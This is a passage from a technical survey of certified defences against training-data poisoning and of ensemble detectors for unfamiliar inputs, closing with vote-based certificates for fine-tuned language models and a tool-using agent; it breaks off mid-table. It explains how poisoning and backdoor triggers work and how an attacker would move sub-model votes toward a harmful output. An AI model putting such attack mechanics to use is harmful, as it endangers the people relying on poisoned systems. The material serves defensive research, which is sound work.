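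Bagging can also provide a certificate, as long as each sub-model's random sample is small. If each sample contains half the data, one bad image reaches half the sub-models. Levine and Feizi considered 60,000 training images with 200 wrong labels and 50 labels per sub-model. Each random sample has a 15.4% chance of including a wrong label, while separate shards expose at most 16.7% of the sub-models to one. The winner's share of the vote must exceed the runner-up's by twice the percentage of sub-models exposed, which is a lead of about 31 points for bagging and 33 for separate shards.

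That small advantage disappears in practice. The bagging proof applies to the vote over all possible random samples, which an operator can only estimate by training many sub-models, and the estimate may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of published CIFAR-10 results, bagging certified fewer than 40% of images against 10 bad examples, with a 0.1% error rate, while Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% with no chance of error. The comparison is not exact because the bagging certificates cover a somewhat more general kind of attack.

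### The lethal dose conjecture

Even with all these improvements, CIFAR-10 certificates guarantee robustness to at most a few dozen poisoned images. The difficulty of the task, rather than the method, may explain this. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that applies to any defence. For a given test input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learning method can reliably get the answer right. The conjecture is that in a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. It assumes an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can both insert and remove examples.

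The reasoning is that a learner needs to see *n* clean examples to understand the task. If a training set of *N* examples contains *N*/*n* bad ones, a random batch of *n* contains one bad example on average, so the learner can't rely on getting a clean batch. For instance, if recognizing a certain picture takes 1,000 clean images and the training set has 50,000, about 50 bad images should defeat any defence.

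Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the learner already knows which pictures belong together and only has to learn the name of each of *k* groups, which takes roughly *k* labelled examples. An attacker who swaps the labels of two groups, or 2/*k* of the data, makes any learner that relies on the labels confuse the two names. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorize each answer separately. They also proved it for classes whose examples form round, overlapping clouds.

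If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best possible defence. An operator can cut *N* examples into *N*/*n* shards of *n* each, and the certificate is a fixed fraction of *N*/*n*. No other voting scheme could improve on this by more than a constant factor, although even that could matter a great deal when the certificate is only nine. Larger gains would have to come from learners that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on more varied distortions of each image. On CIFAR-10, sub-models then reached the same accuracy with half the data, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the attack size the ensemble could withstand. On traffic signs, the attack size it could withstand more than tripled.

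They also looked at an apparent counterexample. A defence that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours tolerated far more poisoned images than Deep Partition Aggregation when the required accuracy was low. When they used nearest-neighbour classifiers as the sub-models in Deep Partition Aggregation, it became about as robust as that defence, so the defence's advantage had come from using a learner that needs little data.

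The conjecture concerns an attack on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overstate the danger from an attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general, because different test inputs may require different poisoned examples. The certified shares reported above have the same bias, since they let the attacker use the whole budget separately on each image. In the Finite Aggregation experiments, 2.3% of test images could be vulnerable to one change in a 50-shard CIFAR-10 training set if the change was chosen separately for each image, but no single change could spoil more than 1.4% of test images at once.

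### Certificates in 2026

So many shards may not be necessary. The basic certificate assumes that changing one label in a shard is enough to switch its sub-model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a shard of 5,000 images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many wrong labels it would take to switch each sub-model to each class, then finds the set of switches that changes the ensemble's vote with the fewest wrong labels. Suppose ten sub-models vote eight to two, the winner also wins ties, and switching any sub-model takes 40 wrong labels. The basic certificate is three wrong labels, but the attacker has to switch four sub-models, which takes 160, so the true certificate is 159.

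With one type of learner on CIFAR-10, this method certified predictions against a median of 219 wrong labels with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data into more shards made the ensemble easier to attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the labels, which did better than ensembles of the same model. One of them kept some CIFAR-10 predictions certified against 1,000 wrong labels, while counting votes across 1,000 shards can certify against at most 500.

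These results cover only wrong labels, not inserted or altered images. The exact calculation is for idealized, infinitely wide networks, which approximate real ones. Using few shards worked better when the learners were strongly restrained from fitting individual labels, but with weaker restraint, more shards helped. Levine and Feizi had already certified 392 with a different learner, compared with 219 here, so the comparison shows how best to use a given learner, not the highest certificate possible.

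Other researchers have applied the method to new kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with networks of linked items, where splitting the data also breaks up the links. With more than about 30 shards, the vote was less accurate than a model that ignored links. Predicting the missing links and labels before the vote generally restored accuracy to 70–80%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the certificates to generated text.

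### When the input carries a trigger

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input, but the certificate covers only changes to the training data. Suppose an attacker adds 12 images of dogs with a yellow square, labelled "cat", to the training data, then gives the ensemble a new picture of a dog with the same square. If the vote is 35 to 10 for dog, the certificate guarantees that an ensemble trained without the 12 images would also classify this picture, with the square, as a dog. It does not guarantee the same result for the picture without the square.

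The difference matters if the square can mislead a clean model, for instance by covering the animal's face. Wang and Feizi therefore claim protection against backdoors only for triggers that would fail if nobody had poisoned the training data. An ordinary sticker probably meets this condition, but a pattern designed to fool image classifiers in general may not.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, remove the condition for small triggers. They train each sub-model on a random sample of the data and add random noise to both the training images and the test image. The certificate then covers an attacker who slightly alters the test image and a limited number of training images. When distinguishing 1s from 7s, the ensemble was certifiably right on more than 45% of test images even if the attacker had altered 2% of the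 training set. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could certify nothing beyond 0.5%. The new method needs 10,000 sub-models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, as well as a tight limit on how much each image may change. In MNIST tests without triggers, doubling that limit removed nearly all the advantage over plain bagging.

Real attacks often fail even with many more poisoned photographs than the certificate covers, which is at most eight for a vote of 16 sub-models. Wang and Feizi placed a black square in the middle of some ImageNet training photographs, relabelled them all as one class, and then put the square on test photographs. With 32 poisoned photographs, a single network gave the attacker's label 70.3% of the time and a vote of 16 sub-models 22.5% of the time. With 384, both did so more than 97% of the time. When the trigger was a single pixel, an attack with 1,281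 poisoned photographs succeeded 67.4% of the time against the single network and 0.35% of the time against the vote.

The dilution described earlier explains this. Each shard receives about 80 of the 1,281 photographs. They make up the same proportion of the shard as of the full training set, but a sub-model needs more than 80 copies to learn such a faint trigger. Wang and Feizi gave each pixel a random weight in the sum of pixel values to make it harder to aim photographs at chosen shards. This doesn't strengthen the certificate, which already assumes perfect aim.

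### A narrow vote as an alarm

The vote margin, the gap between the winning label and the runner-up, is available for every input without extra work, but it is a poor alarm for tampering. A small margin shows that a few changes to the training data could flip the answer, not that anyone made those changes. Sub-models trained on little data also disagree about pictures that are simply hard to classify.

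Wang and colleagues give figures for Deep Partition Aggregation on unpoisoned data, from which one can calculate how often such an alarm would go off falsely. The alarm threshold in the table is between 16% and 20% of the highest possible certificate.

| Dataset and shards | Alarm when the certificate is below | Correctly classified clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 shards | 100 | 4% |
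| Traffic signs, 50 shards | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 shards | 5 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 shards | 20 | 39% |

The alarm would also flag many of the clean images that the vote gets wrong. It might be usable for digits or traffic signs, where a person could check the flagged images. On CIFAR-10 it would mostly flag difficult photographs. More shards allow larger certificates but make the alarm worse, because the sub-models are weaker and disagree more often about ordinary pictures.

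As in the example with ten sub-models, an attack that captures most of the votes may not set off the alarm. Suppose a clean ensemble of 50 would classify a picture of a cat correctly, with 45 votes for cat and three for dog. If poison turns 40 of the cat votes into dog votes, dog wins by 43 to five with a certificate of 18, which is higher than many unpoisoned predictions get. A high certificate is reassuring only if there is reason to believe that the number of bad images is lower than the certificate.

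Knowing which sub-models disagree with the majority could be more useful than knowing how many do. If the same 12 sub-models give the same odd answer to a series of otherwise easy pictures, an operator has 12 shards to inspect. On hard pictures, the sub-models that disagree should vary more from picture to picture. But hashing makes this search harder because it spreads the bad images from one source across many shards. If a few bad images are enough to corrupt a sub-model, almost every sub-model may give the attacker's answer.

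If all the images from a website stayed in one shard, they could change only one vote, and the certificate would be measured in compromised websites instead of images. Wang and Feizi mention a similar method that divides data by time and certifies answers against attacks that start too late or end too soon to change them. Neither arrangement would make the vote margin a better sign of corruption, because one corrupted sub-model in 50 leaves a vote of 49 to one.

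## Classifiers made to differ in order to detect unfamiliar inputs

Training sub-models on separate shards does little to make them disagree about an unfamiliar input, because no shard contains anything like it. Several research groups have therefore trained classifiers to differ, so that an unfamiliar input produces a recognizable pattern in their outputs.

### Leaving out a different group of classes each time

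In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018) divided the classes in a dataset into K groups and trained K classifiers, each of which left out one group. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. With CIFAR-100 and five groups, each classifier was trained to classify pictures from 80 classes and to give uncertain predictions for pictures from the other 20, which served as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

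The method uses entropy, which is higher when a classifier spreads its probability more evenly. During training, each classifier minimizes

*C* + β × max(*m* + *F* − *U*, 0).

Here *C* is the usual penalty for putting too little probability on the right class, *F* is the average entropy on pictures from the classes being learned, and *U* is the average entropy on the left-out pictures. The margin *m* is the gap the designer wants between *U* and *F*, and β sets how heavily a shortfall is penalized. Vyas and colleagues used a margin of 0.4. If *F* is 0.3 and *U* is 0.5, the gap is only 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2β. If *U* rises to 0.7 while *F* stays at 0.3, the penalty disappears and training only has to reduce *C*.

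The margin keeps the classifier from overfitting to the left-out pictures. Vyas and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, pushing the gap as wide as possible instead of using the margin lowered AUROC from 95.7% to 88.3% and classification accuracy from 80.0% to 73.0%. Giving the left-out pictures an extra "unfamiliar" label worked much worse, with an AUROC of 69.0% and an accuracy of 54.2%.

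To score a new picture, the method takes each classifier's highest class probability, subtracts the entropy of that classifier's output, and averages the results over all the classifiers. A low score means the picture is probably unfamiliar. A tractor belongs to one of the 100 classes, and one of the five classifiers left that class out, so that classifier should be unsure and the other four confident. A kitchen belongs to none of the classes, so all five should be unsure. Suppose a confident classifier puts 95% on its top class and an unsure one puts 10%. Ignoring entropy, the tractor's average is 78% and the kitchen's is 10%.

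These classifiers differ in confidence on familiar pictures and have similar confidence on unfamiliar ones. A monitor that relied on the usual warning sign, one classifier differing from the others, would therefore flag the familiar pictures.

Vyas and colleagues compared their method with ODIN, the best earlier detector, which needs only one network. ODIN divides the network's raw class scores by a large number, such as 1,000, before turning them into probabilities. It also changes every pixel slightly to make the network more confident, which tends to raise confidence more on familiar pictures than on unfamiliar ones. Vyas and colleagues borrowed both steps, but changed the pixels to lower entropy. Their method depends heavily on the pixel changes. In one test, it missed 53.5% of unfamiliar pictures without them and 23.0% with them.

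The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar pictures each method missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones. Both methods used the same type of network.

| Unfamiliar pictures | CIFAR-10, ODIN | CIFAR-10, leave-out | CIFAR-100, ODIN | CIFAR-100, leave-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, cropped | 4.3% | 1.2% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| Objects, resized | 7.5% | 2.9% | 44.3% | 20.5% |
| Scenes, cropped | 8.7% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
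| Scenes, resized | 3.8% | 0.8% | 44.0% | 16.2% |
| Uniform noise | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 38.5% |

The leave-out classifiers missed far fewer photographs than ODIN but did badly on random noise. With another type of network trained on CIFAR-100, they missed 99.9% of the uniform noise images. This may be because the left-out classes are all photographs, so the classifiers are never trained on images that look like television static.

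The results also depend on how the classes are grouped. Vyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random groupings, and for photographs the average was always worse than the main result. For resized objects with CIFAR-100, the classifiers missed 26.6% on average, compared with 20.5% in the main result, which is still much better than ODIN. On noise, the results varied widely between groupings. The number of groups mattered less. In one test, the classifiers missed 32.4% of the pictures with three groups, 23.0% with five and 23.9% with twenty.

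### Hidden help from the test data

The left-out classes were supposed to replace real unfamiliar pictures, but Vyas and colleagues still used real ones to choose their settings. They tuned the method on iSUN, a set of 8,925 photographs of scenes. After each pass through the training data, they kept the version of the classifier that best detected the iSUN pictures, as long as its accuracy was within two percentage points of the best so far. Two of their four photographic test sets also contained scenes. An operator who doesn't know what the next unfamiliar input will look like can't tune a detector this way. ODIN's designers gave it an even greater advantage by tuning it on samples from the same set used to test it.

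*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) proposed a detector with no settings to tune. The last layer of an image classifier normally compares a list of numbers describing the picture with a list for each class. In this method, the layer compares only the directions of the two lists, not their sizes, using a measure called cosine similarity. The detector flags the picture as unfamiliar if even the most similar class has a low similarity.

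They then trained five of these networks on all the classes, changing only the random starting weights, and averaged the similarities. When they reran the leave-out method, their own ensemble had the higher AUROC in 34 of 58 tests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, their ensemble scored 98.2% and the leave-out ensemble 75.8%. The leave-out ensemble's largest lead was 4.3 points, on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, where it scored 96.3% to their ensemble's 92.0%.

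Leaving out classes sometimes does worse in this comparison, but that doesn't show that random starting weights are a better source of variety, because most of the improvement came from the new output layer. On the house numbers, a single network with that layer scored 96.9%, while a single ordinary network scored 77.4%, slightly more than the five leave-out classifiers used together.

Techapanurak and colleagues also found that the cropped test pictures, which many researchers had used, had a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake. With CIFAR-100, removing the frame from the cropped scenes cut the leave-out ensemble's AUROC from 97.1% to 90.8%, so some of that method's success on cropped pictures came from detecting the frame. Their own ensemble's AUROC fell only from 97.8% to 96.7%.

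### Giving each model a different arbitrary label

Another approach is to wait until some unfamiliar inputs have arrived and use them, without labels, to make the models differ. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, by Tifrea, Stavarache and Yang, gives the example of a hospital that classifies X-rays automatically. At the end of each week, the hospital has a batch of new, unlabelled X-rays. Most show known conditions, but some may show a new disease, and the hospital wants to know which ones a doctor should examine.

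The method makes several copies of the hospital's existing classifier. For each copy, it assigns one arbitrary label to the whole batch, such as "healthy" for one, "pneumonia" for another and "fracture" for a third. Each copy then trains on the original, correctly labelled X-rays together with the batch under that copy's label.

The label "pneumonia" on a healthy lung in the batch conflicts with thousands of correctly labelled healthy lungs in the training set, so a network usually takes a long time to memorize it. No correctly labelled examples contradict the label on an X-ray of the new disease, so the network learns that label much sooner. Training must stop after the network has learned to call the new disease "pneumonia" but before it has memorized the wrong label for the healthy lung. All the copies will then still recognize the healthy lung, but each will give its own arbitrary label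 to the new disease.

Tifrea and colleagues decide when to stop training each copy by checking its accuracy on a separate set of labelled, familiar pictures. This accuracy starts to fall when the copy begins to learn the wrong labels for familiar pictures, so they keep the version with the highest accuracy. They prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a simple two-layer network when the data forms well-separated clusters. The evidence for larger networks is experimental.

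Each picture's score is the average distance between pairs of models, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. Two models that are certain of different answers are a distance of 1 apart. When the familiar data was CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar data was house numbers, the pairwise score gave an AUROC of 100%, while the entropy of the averaged prediction gave 36%, which is worse than guessing. For ordinary ensembles, the pairwise score was slightly worse than entropy on average, because their members differed too little for it to measure.

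Most of the tests treated half the classes in a dataset as familiar and the other half as new. Telling these halves apart is harder than telling photographs from house numbers. The unlabelled batch contained equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, as did the separate set of pictures used for testing. The table shows the false-alarm rate when each method catches 95% of the unfamiliar pictures. The ordinary ensemble had five models, and the new method had three. The "single separator" is one network trained to tell the original training set from the new batch.

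| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary ensemble | Single separator | Different arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| House-number digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 31% | 60% | 27% |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10 | 61% | 57% | 43% |
| Two halves of CIFAR-100 | 65% | 87% | 59% |

When the unfamiliar pictures look very different from the familiar ones, a single separator does just as well, so there is little reason to train several models. The arbitrary labels help on the harder tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 43% would still send nearly half of the familiar pictures to a doctor. The hospital would probably accept more misses to reduce false alarms. On a set of medical images, the method achieved an average AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

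Training the copies took about five minutes on two graphics processors in these experiments, which is fast enough for a weekly check. But the method can't check a single X-ray as it arrives, because it needs a batch to train on. The batch also has to contain at least a few examples of the new disease, because one strange X-ray among thousands may influence the copies too little for them to learn its arbitrary label.

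### A test based on how easy it is to disagree

Some methods test whether a whole group of inputs has changed. For example, a hospital that uses a classifier from elsewhere might have scans from its first 20 patients and want to know whether the classifier still works. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced a test for this called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original training labels but contradict the existing classifier on the new scans.

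This is hard to do if the new scans resemble the training scans, because a classifier that calls a typical healthy scan diseased will also get similar training scans wrong. If the new scans are unlike the training data, the training labels put few limits on how to classify them, and the new classifier can contradict the old one while making few extra errors on the training scans. How easily the two classifiers can be made to disagree therefore indicates how far the new scans lie outside what the training data covers.

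For each new scan, the classifier's penalty is

−(1/(*N* − 1)) Σ log *g*(*c*),

where *N* is the number of classes, *g*(*c*) is the probability the new classifier gives to class *c*, and the sum covers every class except the existing classifier's answer. Suppose there are three classes and the existing classifier answers A. If the new classifier gives A 80% and the others 10% each, the penalty is 2.30. If it gives A nothing and the others 50% each, the penalty falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value.

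Agreement with the training data has to come first, so Ginsberg and colleagues multiply the penalty on each new scan by 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of new scans. With 20 new scans, if each correct training example earned one point, each disagreement would earn 1/21 of a point, and disagreeing on all 20 would not make up for getting one training example wrong. They also stop training if accuracy on separate familiar data falls by more than 5%.

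A single new classifier may not disagree with the existing one on every scan where the training data allows a different answer. The procedure therefore trains up to five new classifiers in turn, each trained to disagree only on the scans where all the earlier ones still agree with the existing classifier. The final disagreement rate is the share of scans on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the existing one.

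Some disagreement occurs even on familiar scans, so the rate means little by itself. To find the normal range, the operator runs the procedure 100 times, each time on a random set of 20 scans from the original source that the classifier didn't train on. If the rate for the new hospital is higher than about 95 of the 100 normal rates, the test reports a change. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The 100 runs need only the original data, so the operator can do them before collecting any new scans.

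Ginsberg and colleagues also used a version that measures the entropy of the classifiers' averaged prediction on each scan and compares the two sets of entropies. They tested both versions on three changes: a newer collection of photographs made to imitate CIFAR-10, tissue slides from another hospital, and records of heart patients from other health systems. The table shows how often the entropy version and an ordinary ensemble that also used entropy detected each change.

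| Change | Method | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer photographs | Ordinary ensemble | 33% | 52% | 68% |
| | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Slides from another hospital | Ordinary ensemble | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart patients elsewhere | Ordinary ensemble | 13% | 32% | 64% |
| | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |

Detectron's advantage over the ordinary ensemble is largest on tissue slides, where ten slides were usually enough for detection. On photographs, there is no clear difference with 10 or 20 samples, because each figure comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of about five points. The comparison on heart patients is less direct because Detectron used decision trees and the ordinary ensemble used neural networks. With 100 patients, the ordinary ensemble matched Detectron.

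Forcing the classifiers to disagree made an especially large difference when the test counted different answers. With 50 slides from another hospital, an ordinary ensemble disagreed so little that this count detected the change no more than 13% of the time, while Detectron's count detected it 96% of the time. Classifiers that differ only by chance may all treat the new slides similarly, even though the training data allowed other answers.

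Ginsberg and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, disagreement implies that two sources of data differ. Suppose a new classifier agrees with the existing one on the training data, and we count their disagreements on *n* unseen inputs from each source. If the sources are the same, each is equally likely to produce more disagreements, and sometimes they tie. With *n* = 10, they tie at least 17.6% of the time, so the new source produces more disagreements at most 41.2% of the time. If the true probability is higher than that, the sources must differ. The theorem doesn't directly cover Detectron, which measures disagreement on the same scans it trains on, to avoid splitting a small sample in two. Its false-alarm rate comes instead from the 100 comparison runs.

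The test can still fail if training goes on too long, because the classifiers learn to disagree about almost everything, including familiar inputs, and the difference disappears. It may also fail if the type of model is too simple to express the disagreement. The 100 comparison runs can require up to 500 short training runs, plus up to five for each new sample, although each training run starts from the existing classifier and needs few steps.

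When Ginsberg and colleagues tried Detectron on a classifier trained only on pictures of light-skinned celebrities, the method quickly flagged pictures of people with other skin tones. They warned that if hospitals respond to such alarms only by refusing to use the model, the flagged patients may get worse care. Collecting more varied training data would be a better remedy.

*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) detects harmful changes in data using Detectron, which needs little tuning and performs best among the methods considered when there are fewer than 100 samples.

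### Exposing a misleading feature

Some flaws appear throughout the training data, so no way of slicing it would confine them to one slice. For instance, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can score well by looking for the drain, but then miss patients who still need treatment, since they don't have a drain yet. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to rely on the same easy feature. Training them on random shards of the data probably wouldn't help, because the drains would appear in every shard.

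*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addressed this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, on the same labelled data. It also uses unlabelled pictures in which the easy feature and the real one don't always occur together, such as pictures of some healthy patients with drains and some sick patients without them. All the heads must classify the labelled data correctly, but their answers on the unlabelled pictures should be statistically independent. One head may then rely on the drain and another on the lung.

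Training the heads to give independent answers works better here than training them to give opposite ones, because a head that always reversed another head's answers on the unlabelled pictures would still depend on the drain. After training, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head that is most accurate on these becomes the classifier.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training set, every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using labelled pictures to choose the better network raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 labelled pictures.

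*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT, which trains separate networks in sequence. The first trains normally. The second must fit the same training data but disagree with the first on a set of unlabelled pictures. In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training data, but the colours in the test data were random. An ordinary network learned the colours and scored 12.3%, close to guessing. The better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%.

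The disagreement also makes the ensemble less confident about unfamiliar pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used pictures from the other five as the unlabelled data, and tested the networks on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 90%, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. Accuracy on familiar pictures was almost the same, at 92% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT.

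The result depends on the unlabelled pictures. If they are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second network can learn to give a different answer only on pictures that look like them, and keep using the same misleading feature for everything else. That would defeat the purpose of D-BAT, but it is what the hospital wants when it assigns arbitrary labels to find a new disease.

Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT's accuracy depended on the choice of unlabelled pictures. They used images that each joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit predicted the right answer during training but not during testing. An ordinary network scored 50%, no better than guessing. D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures contained cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they contained other things, such as frogs and cats.

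### Ensemble detectors in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary ensembles detect unfamiliar images well, even when their members aren't trained to differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar data. An ensemble of separately trained networks did better than a single network and two substitutes that need less computation. BatchEnsemble, one of the substitutes, saves computation by sharing most weights among its members, and it behaved more like a single model than a true ensemble.

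Adding members to an ensemble helps, but the gains soon become small. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) introduces a method that uses one trained model to estimate a range for each class probability instead of a single value. The method scored 0.885 out of 1 at detecting house numbers. The best ensemble of five scored 0.943, and increasing it to ten members raised the score only to 0.953. An ensemble of five Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, scored 0.843, lower than the single-model method.

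The ranking can also change with the task. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks and finds that the best detector depends on the dataset and the type of model. Small ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than ordinary ensembles on both familiar and unfamiliar data. With 10 or 20 members, they still detected unfamiliar inputs better but made worse predictions on familiar ones. An operator may therefore need one ensemble for detection and another for prediction.

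*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several detectors without training several models, by applying different scoring formulas to one trained network. It did better than other methods that work on an already trained network, on both CIFAR and the much larger ImageNet. Such a detector takes less compute to run than several models, but it can't show whether models trained on other data would have given a different answer.

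The older methods are harder to apply to language models. A language model that sorts messages into a few categories could use them much as an image classifier does. But a model that writes free text has no short list of classes to leave out, and no obvious arbitrary label to attach to a week of prompts. Hundreds of short training runs for a test like Detectron's would also take far more compute for a model with billions of parameters than for a small image classifier. Designers can reduce the compute needed by fine-tuning each sub-model on its own slice from the same base model.

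## Language models fine-tuned on separate shards

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker divided the fine-tuning data into shards, fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on each, and had the copies vote on every token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to change before the vote could produce a particular harmful text.

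In one hypothetical use, an assistant at a financial firm prepares a money transfer. The software colours each token of the transfer according to its certificate, and an employee checks any detail with a low certificate by hand. A low certificate means that the sub-models were divided, so the colours show the employee which details they disagreed on.

### Why text needs a different certificate

A certificate for an image classifier compares votes on the same picture before and after an attack. But a language model's input changes with each token it writes, because that token becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Suppose an ensemble starts a laboratory procedure with "Add", and 18 of 20 sub-models then vote for "2" as the start of a quantity. If an attacker changes the first word to "Pipette", that count no longer applies, because the sub-models are voting on a different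 text and may split differently.

The number of possible answers is also vast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and most of the differences between them are harmless. For example, beginning cleaning instructions with "You" instead of "To" doesn't make them more dangerous, but telling the reader to mix bleach with ammonia does, because the mixture gives off poisonous gas.

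Ghitu and Wicker define two kinds of guarantee. An output is stable against *k* changes to the training data if no set of *k* changes can alter any of its tokens. It is valid against *k* changes if no such set can make the model produce a harmful text that the operator has specified in advance. Stability suits outputs such as a chemical quantity, where any change could matter, while validity is enough for cleaning advice, which can be worded in many acceptable ways.

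A certificate is valid only for the wording the operator named, so one against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach". Many attackers care about the meaning, not the words. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that insert a specific word from attacks that aim at a concept, such as getting any kind of insult into the reply. An operator would need a separate certificate for every phrasing of an insult.

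### Moving votes to a harmful token

To certify validity for one token, the algorithm computes the smallest number of training examples an attacker must change to make that token win. It assumes that changing one example can switch one sub-model's vote to any token. The attacker always needs the fewest changes by switching votes to the target from whichever token is in the lead.

Suppose 20 sub-models vote on the first word of a procedure. "Add" gets eight votes, "Pipette" seven and "Heat" five, while "Mix", the harmful target, gets none.

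| Votes moved | Add | Pipette | Heat | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The attacker first moves a vote from "Add" to "Mix", which leaves "Add" level with "Pipette". The next four moves take votes from both of these words until each has five, the same as "Heat". Taking votes from "Heat" earlier would add to "Mix" without lowering the leaders' totals. After five moves all four words are tied, and a sixth makes "Mix" the winner. If "Mix" loses ties, the ensemble can withstand five changes without producing it.

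The basic certificate for the same vote is zero, because switching one sub-model from "Add" to "Pipette" changes the winner. So an operator who only wants to keep "Mix" out can have a useful guarantee even when the sub-models disagree about what to write.

### From one token to a conversation

A certificate for a longer text can build on the certificates for its tokens. Suppose the first four tokens can withstand nine, six, three and eight changes. If the attacker makes at most three changes, the first token stays the same, so the second vote uses the same text as before, and the same reasoning applies up to the fourth token. The four tokens together can therefore withstand three changes. A fourth change might alter the third token, and the fourth token's certificate of eight would then no longer apply.

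For validity, the algorithm gives the sub-models the beginning of the harmful phrase and calculates how many changes would make them continue it. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number over all positions. Even the largest number would be a sound bound, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote. The smallest is more cautious, and is more appropriate if a user might type the start of the phrase into the prompt.

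Voting on every token is slow because all the sub-models must wait for each result before they continue. In the phrase-level version, each sub-model writes several tokens on its own, and the ensemble treats the whole phrase as one vote. The sub-models wait less often, but longer phrases split the votes among more answers. For example, "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" count as different answers, so sub-models that agree on the substance can still produce a narrow vote. With five-token phrases, checking validity took a fifth as many runs of the sub-models and gave similar guarantees.

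The multi-turn version covers an attacker who needs several harmful replies, for example because the user asks "Are you sure?" after the first one. Suppose five sub-models vote on three replies, and each reply wins by three votes to two. Sub-models 1, 2 and 3 support the first reply, 3, 4 and 5 the second, and 1, 2 and 4 the third. One poisoned example could overturn any single reply, but overturning all three takes at least two because no sub-model supports them all. For larger cases, an optimization program searches for how to spread a fixed number of poisoned examples over the shards to overturn the most replies.

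### Choosing tools with 500 sub-models

The largest experiment concerned an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling outside software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 example requests involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They also tried a version that took less compute because it trained only the last three of the model's 16 layers.

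| Model | Correct tool chosen | Median certificate | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 40% | none | 0.3 seconds |
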